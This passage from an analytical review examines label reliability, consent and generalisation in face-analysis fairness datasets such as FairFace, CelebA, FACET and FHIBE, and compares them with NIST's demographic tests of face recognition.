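Khan and Fu measured agreement among the four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On FairFace's photographs it was 0.67 for faces labelled Black, 0.60 for South Asian, 0.58 for Asian and 0.44 for white, the lowest value for any category in any of the datasets. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) reports a similar result. Its own race classifier matched 84% of FairFace's labels on 1,000 images and did worst on white faces. The paper suggests subjective annotation may be the reason.

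Classifiers could also disagree because one learned from celebrity portraits and another from snapshots. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers trained on the same dataset mostly agreed more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, even though each had less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets define race differently. But the thirds of a dataset also share a style of photograph, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations as clearly as they suggest.

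Khan and Fu's test on ethnic groups is more direct, though it used only 27 to 49 photographs of each. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Filipinos (0.47) and Ethiopians (0.58). Agreement was far higher for Gambians (0.89) than for Ethiopians. Khan and Fu argue that the categories rest partly on stereotypes, and that datasets may agree about who is Black because they contain a narrow range of Black faces. If they're right, a classifier's accuracy on FairFace's Black women may differ from its accuracy on Ethiopian women.

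### Letting a model choose which labels to re-check

Kärkkäinen and Joo re-checked only the FairFace labels that differed from their model's predictions, a method that tends to miss consistent mistakes. Suppose that workers mislabel 100 of 1,000 faces, and that 60 of these mistakes follow a pattern, such as assigning people with a certain look to the wrong race. If the model learns this pattern, its predictions will match those 60 wrong labels, and the researchers will correct only the other 40.

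The corrected dataset is better, but a new model with the same habit can score 100% on it, while a model that labels every face correctly scores 94%. Because such habits affect particular kinds of face, the remaining errors will be concentrated in particular groups.

Lu and Zhong's study has the same weakness. Their model agreed with 79.5% of CelebA's labels, and they report a figure of 89.1% after a majority vote that included the reviewers. But the reviewers saw only the disputed labels, so any mistake the model shared with CelebA's annotators counts as correct.

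A random check of the undisputed labels would fix this. Wu and colleagues also used classifiers to sort the photographs when they corrected the mouth labels. But people audited the photographs on which the classifiers agreed, and accepted a batch only if its estimated error was low enough. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), who built the face recognition benchmark *UFPR-PEs* from videos of Brazilian politicians, warn that results become circular when a benchmark is built with the help of models similar to those it tests. They used software to pick out each politician's face, and annotators then reviewed every extracted frame, regardless of the software's decision.

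Diano and colleagues' test was still somewhat circular. They called a frame "hard" if a model scored it as dissimilar to the politician's official portrait. The recognition model they tested then did worse than chance at matching the hard frames, which is less surprising if similar models produced both sets of scores.

### The binary gender label

"Male" is the most consistent label in CelebA, with contradictions in only 12 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs, but it isn't accurate enough to rank the best classifiers. Wu and colleagues judged the label to be wrong for 4.2% of the images marked "Male" and 0.2% of the others, or about 1.9% of the dataset. That is higher than the error rates of the CelebA gender classifiers in earlier experiments, which were 1.1% to 1.6%.

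Agreement among strangers also doesn't show whether the person in the picture would agree. Serianni and colleagues object that the label forces people into two categories and rests on the assumption that their appearance reveals their gender identity. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* points out that sex assigned at birth, gender identity and gender expression are not binary. Both papers still use the label, as does *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, which limits its conclusions to perceived gender.

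An audit cannot detect a classifier's mistake if the annotators made the same one. If annotators labelled a transgender woman "Male" and the classifier does too, the audit counts the answer as correct. Neither CelebA nor FairFace has a correct label for non-binary people, so an audit that uses these labels cannot measure how a classifier treats them.

### "Attractive" as a prediction target

Many fairness experiments train classifiers to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label, but two annotators disagreed on that label for 38% of faces. Fabris and colleagues class "Attractive" and "Big Nose" as highly subjective, and call "Double Chin" potentially offensive.

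The "Attractive" label also reflects different standards for women and men. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* grouped the other 39 attributes into clusters of traits that tend to occur together. Women got the label more often overall. But compared with a youthful, feminine cluster, a cluster of traits like grey hair, facial hair and heavier build lowered the odds of the label much more for women than for men. In models trained to predict the label, body-size traits counted against women and were roughly neutral for men.

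*Fairness GAN* defends the use of the label as a stand-in for a biased human decision, such as hiring. This works for research on demographic parity, which doesn't assume the recorded decisions were right, but not for research on equalized odds or worst-group accuracy. A classifier that perfectly copied the annotators' double standard would score perfectly on both of those measures.

Replacing CelebA's "attractive" label with a geometric one doesn't clearly make the label more reliable. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) trained models on the golden ratio, facial symmetry and classical proportions. These models discriminated less by gender than a model trained on CelebA's label. But the researchers could choose cutoffs that made about half of the faces "attractive", and at those cutoffs the genders were about evenly represented, so the new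 labels were close to gender parity before training. There is little reason to think these labels measure attractiveness.

### The case for perceived categories

The main defence of FairFace's approach is that discrimination often depends on how people look to others. An employer who rejects an applicant for being Black acts on an impression, whatever the applicant would write on a census form. Khan and Fu attribute a version of this argument to Hanna and colleagues, who hold that fairness research can't ignore racial categories because how others perceive a person's race affects that person. Khan and Fu also cite Benthall and Haynes, who want to replace the categories because using them to measure fairness risks making them seem natural and fixed.

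*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) argues that self-reported labels suit studies of how a model treats its users' identities, while outside judgements suit studies of how it handles different appearances. By that standard, perceived race is a reasonable label for testing whether a model calls Black-looking men criminals, but perceived gender is a poor one for testing whether it misgenders people, because misgendering depends on the person's own identity.

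The defence also depends on whose perceptions the labels record. Khan and Fu cite research showing that observers' identities affect how they classify others, and note that someone considered Black in the United States may not be considered Black in Brazil. Three Mechanical Turk workers, or CelebA's annotators in mainland China, may not see a face the way an American employer would.

The defence also doesn't justify reducing several perceptions to one. If two workers see a woman as Latino and one sees her as white, FairFace labels her Latino, though some of the people she meets will treat her as white. *FACET* (2023), an image dataset of people that NH-Fair also used, keeps all three annotators' answers on skin tone. With race labels kept this way, an auditor could check whether a classifier is as accurate on faces that only some annotators see as Black as it is on faces that all of them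 do.

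## Whether results on these datasets carry over to other images and deployed systems

A classifier's accuracy on FairFace or CelebA measures how often it agreed with one set of annotators about one kind of photograph. On other photographs, accuracy can fall much further for some groups than for others. The gender classifier trained on CelebA in the Multiaccuracy Boost experiment did well on CelebA's test photographs. On LFW+a, it mislabelled almost a quarter of the women and hardly any of the men, a gap nobody could have predicted from its overall accuracy on CelebA.

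### What changes outside the datasets

Many deployed systems verify identity, which is a different task from classifying gender. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page lists separate programmes for face analysis, such as estimating age, and for verifying identity. A woman whom a classifier mistakes for a man may still be easy to match with her passport photograph, and verification software may confuse two women whose gender a classifier gets right.

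The photographs differ too. FairFace consists mostly of Flickr snapshots and CelebA of celebrity pictures, whereas a border agency uses fixed cameras and frontal poses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page explains that the camera can create a gap between groups, for example if it underexposes dark skin or if nobody adjusts it for very tall or very short people. A test on existing Flickr photographs can't predict the effect of a badly placed camera.

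A different mix of people changes the overall accuracy even if the accuracy for each subgroup stays the same. IBM's service averaged 90.0% over FairFace's 14 combinations of race and gender in 2019. With the same subgroup accuracies, the average would have been 84.3% if all its users had been Black and half of them women. An auditor can adjust for a different mix this way only if the accuracy for each subgroup carries over.

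Both datasets are also old. CelebA and the Flickr collection behind FairFace date from 2014, so they contain few pictures from recent phones. *FACET*, an image dataset from Meta, contains more face masks than older datasets because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Whether models have already seen the photographs

Training data collected from the web may include the test photographs. CLIP's training data likely includes some FairFace images. When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, it disclosed that the training data included a filtered part of YFCC-100M, the Flickr collection that supplied most of FairFace's faces. OpenAI also found that 21.5% of the images in another test set built from that collection were in CLIP's training data.

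The overlap raised CLIP's accuracy on that other test by only 0.2 percentage points, probably because a photograph's caption seldom contains the answer to the test question. The same reasoning applies to FairFace, since captions rarely give the race and age band of the people pictured. A model trained on FairFace's or CelebA's published labels would have a much larger advantage.

Overlap could also affect groups unequally. OpenAI kept photographs with English titles or descriptions, which may have favoured pictures from English-speaking countries, and many of FairFace's white faces come from the United States.

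Newer datasets don't fully avoid the problem. FACET's images come from Segment Anything 1 Billion, which Meta built to train its own image model. NIST's tests are the safest in this respect because developers send their software to NIST and never receive the photographs.

### FACET: skin tone and hair type

FACET contains 32,000 images of 50,000 people and is designed for testing software that finds people in a scene or names what they do, such as "guitarist" or "nurse". Trained annotators from several regions labelled each person's apparent age group, gender presentation, hair and other features. For skin tone, three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring tones from the ten on the Monk scale. This scale represents dark skin better than the Fitzpatrick scale does.

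The researchers left race out of FACET, arguing that it isn't a visually salient category. FACET therefore can't show whether a gap found on FairFace between, say, East Asian and white faces carries over to other images. The dataset is also unbalanced. Annotators saw 67% of the people as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and only 5% as over 65.

In one experiment, researchers tested Faster R-CNN, a standard program that draws a box around each person, on people grouped by both skin tone and hair type. The table shows how often its box closely matched the annotators' box, meaning that the overlap was at least 75% of the total area the two boxes covered.

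| Hair type | Three lightest tones | Three darkest tones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 87.8% | 77.5% | 10.3 points |
| Dreadlocks | 94.8% | 85.7% | 9.1 points |
| Coily | 87.3% | 80.9% | 6.4 points |
| Curly | 84.7% | 83.7% | 1.0 points |
| Wavy | 85.5% | 84.8% | 0.7 points |
| Straight | 84.8% | 85.6% | −0.8 points |

Across all hair types, the gap between the lightest and darkest skin tones was 4.6 points. The gap was twice as large for some hair types and almost zero for others. Some groups, such as lighter-skinned people with dreadlocks, are probably small, so the gaps for individual hair types are uncertain.

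When the researchers required only a 50% overlap, the program found at least 96.7% of people in each of the 12 groups. The disparity is therefore mostly in how precisely it drew the boxes, and in many applications an imprecise box matters less than a missed person.

FACET's results for CLIP resemble the occupational stereotypes that Desai and colleagues found with FairFace photographs. CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 points more often when they looked more stereotypically female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked more stereotypically male. Unlike FairFace, FACET labels what people are doing, so these differences are errors and not just associations.

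### FHIBE: photographs from people who agreed

Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) by paying people for photographs of themselves. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people. The people come from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

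Before taking part, people learned that Sony would publish their photographs and that others might misuse them, for example in deepfakes. They signed a consent form and earned at least the local minimum wage. Anyone can later withdraw, in which case Sony publishes a new version without that person's pictures and tells users to delete the old one. This protects the participants, but two scores may then come from slightly different sets of photographs.

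FHIBE avoids one of FairFace's main problems, labels chosen by strangers, because its participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone. Its creators compared it with 27 existing datasets and, according to Nature Asia, concluded that it sets a higher standard for diversity and consent and can reveal a wider variety of biases.

Sony's dataset is still small for intersectional work. Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people each. If a program is right about 36 of 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 77% to 96%. The actual groups are unequal, with too few older people. Sony also accepted only adults who passed an English test, and excluded residents of mainland China and four US states.

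The dataset is small partly because of cost. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. At that rate, a dataset as large as FairFace would cost over $3 million. Sony spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal services and software, not counting the work of 25 staff.

### Consent and licences

Nobody asked the people in FairFace or CelebA for permission. FairFace contains faces from public photographs, and its Creative Commons licence allows commercial use with attribution. The licence covers copyright and doesn't show that the people pictured consented. CelebA's images also came from the internet, but they may be used only for non-commercial research.

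| Dataset | Source of photographs | Who chose the demographic labels | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Mostly Flickr | Crowd workers | Any, with attribution |
| CelebA | Celebrity pictures from the internet | Paid annotators | Non-commercial research |
| FACET | Segment Anything collection | Trained annotators | Evaluation only |
| FHIBE | Paid participants | The participants | Evaluation, and work on detecting or reducing bias |

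These terms limit what anyone can learn about deployed systems. According to *FHIBE*, a Springer Nature Communities post by that dataset's creators, developers previously had to either use public datasets with privacy and copyright risks or not test for bias at all.

FHIBE doesn't fully solve this, because its terms forbid users to predict the participants' gender or race, or to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation or law enforcement. Researchers therefore can't repeat the FairFace audits of gender classifiers on it, though they can use it to test whether software recognises that two photographs show the same person.

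### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from real government systems at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The samples are large enough to study combinations of age, sex and region that have almost no photographs in FairFace. But these people posed for a visa, a border check or a police record and, unlike FHIBE's participants, didn't volunteer for a test.

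Most of NIST's photographs have no race label, so NIST groups people by where they were born. It leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as the United States, Britain and France, because birthplace is a poor guide to ethnicity there. So the results don't directly describe groups such as Black people born in America.

In its one-to-one tests, which compare photographs in pairs, NIST measures false matches for all 50 combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. It compares only people from the same combination and uses one threshold for everyone. For false non-matches, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, the public table compares only regions.

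NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes a chart of false match rates for a program from the company Innovatrics. These are the rates for people over 65 from two of the countries:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Men born in Poland | 1 in 12,600 |
| Women born in Poland | 1 in 1,700 |
| Men born in Nigeria | 1 in 590 |
| Women born in Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

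Sex and birthplace interact very strongly here when measured in percentage points, but hardly at all when measured in ratios. Adding their separate effects predicts a rate of about 1 in 450 for the Nigerian women, which is far from the actual rate, while multiplying them predicts 1 in 79, which is close to it. The rate also varied with age, and was about 1 in 850 for Nigerian women aged 20 to 35.

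### Searching a database

Small false match rates add up when software compares a photograph with a whole database. If each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* other people returns at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With 100 other people from the same group, this is 75% for the Nigerian women over 65 and 0.8% for the Polish men. NIST warns that the formula doesn't fit every program, since some don't compare the photograph with each person separately. It therefore tests searches directly, using eight groups defined by two sexes and four regions of birth, but not by age.

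Differences between groups varied widely by program. One program produced false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while for another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arose because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. Adjusting for those numbers reduces the difference to about 60-fold.

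NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that false matches vary more between groups than missed matches do. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that disparities remain in the latest one-to-one results.

Critics object that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that large differences in false matches appear even with high-quality portraits, so poor quality can't be their only cause. It accepts that poor photographs cause more missed matches, and that nobody has fully worked out how they affect the differences in false matches. NIST's figures are strong evidence that a program has a disparity, but weaker evidence of how large that disparity would be on images from a shop's security camera.

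### Where the findings agree, and where they can't be compared

NIST's results support the general lesson of the audits of gender classifiers. In both, systems perform badly on women of African origin, averages over a single attribute understate how badly, and performance varies greatly between products.

However, the same groups don't always do worst. NIST found that many face recognition programs had high false match rates for East Asian women, but on FairFace, IBM's gender classifier was almost as accurate on East Asian women as on white women. A gender classifier only has to tell women from men, whereas recognition software has to tell East Asian women from one another. Good results on FairFace are therefore no evidence that a recognition system is safe for a group.

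The sizes of the gaps can't be compared, because a difference of several percentage points in gender accuracy and a 60-fold difference in false matches measure different kinds of mistakes. The false match rate also depends on where the operator sets the threshold. NIST's recognition tests don't measure anything like CelebA's labels for smiling and hair, so they can't confirm or contradict the experiments on blond men.

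Age estimation offers a closer comparison, since FairFace also has age labels. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest programs submitted to NIST. But Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the programs' rankings change with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold. A shop that checks whether customers are over 18 would need results for young people near that age, on pictures like those from its own camera. FairFace can't provide these results, because its age bands around 18 are 10 to 19 and 20 to 29, and its age labels are strangers' guesses.
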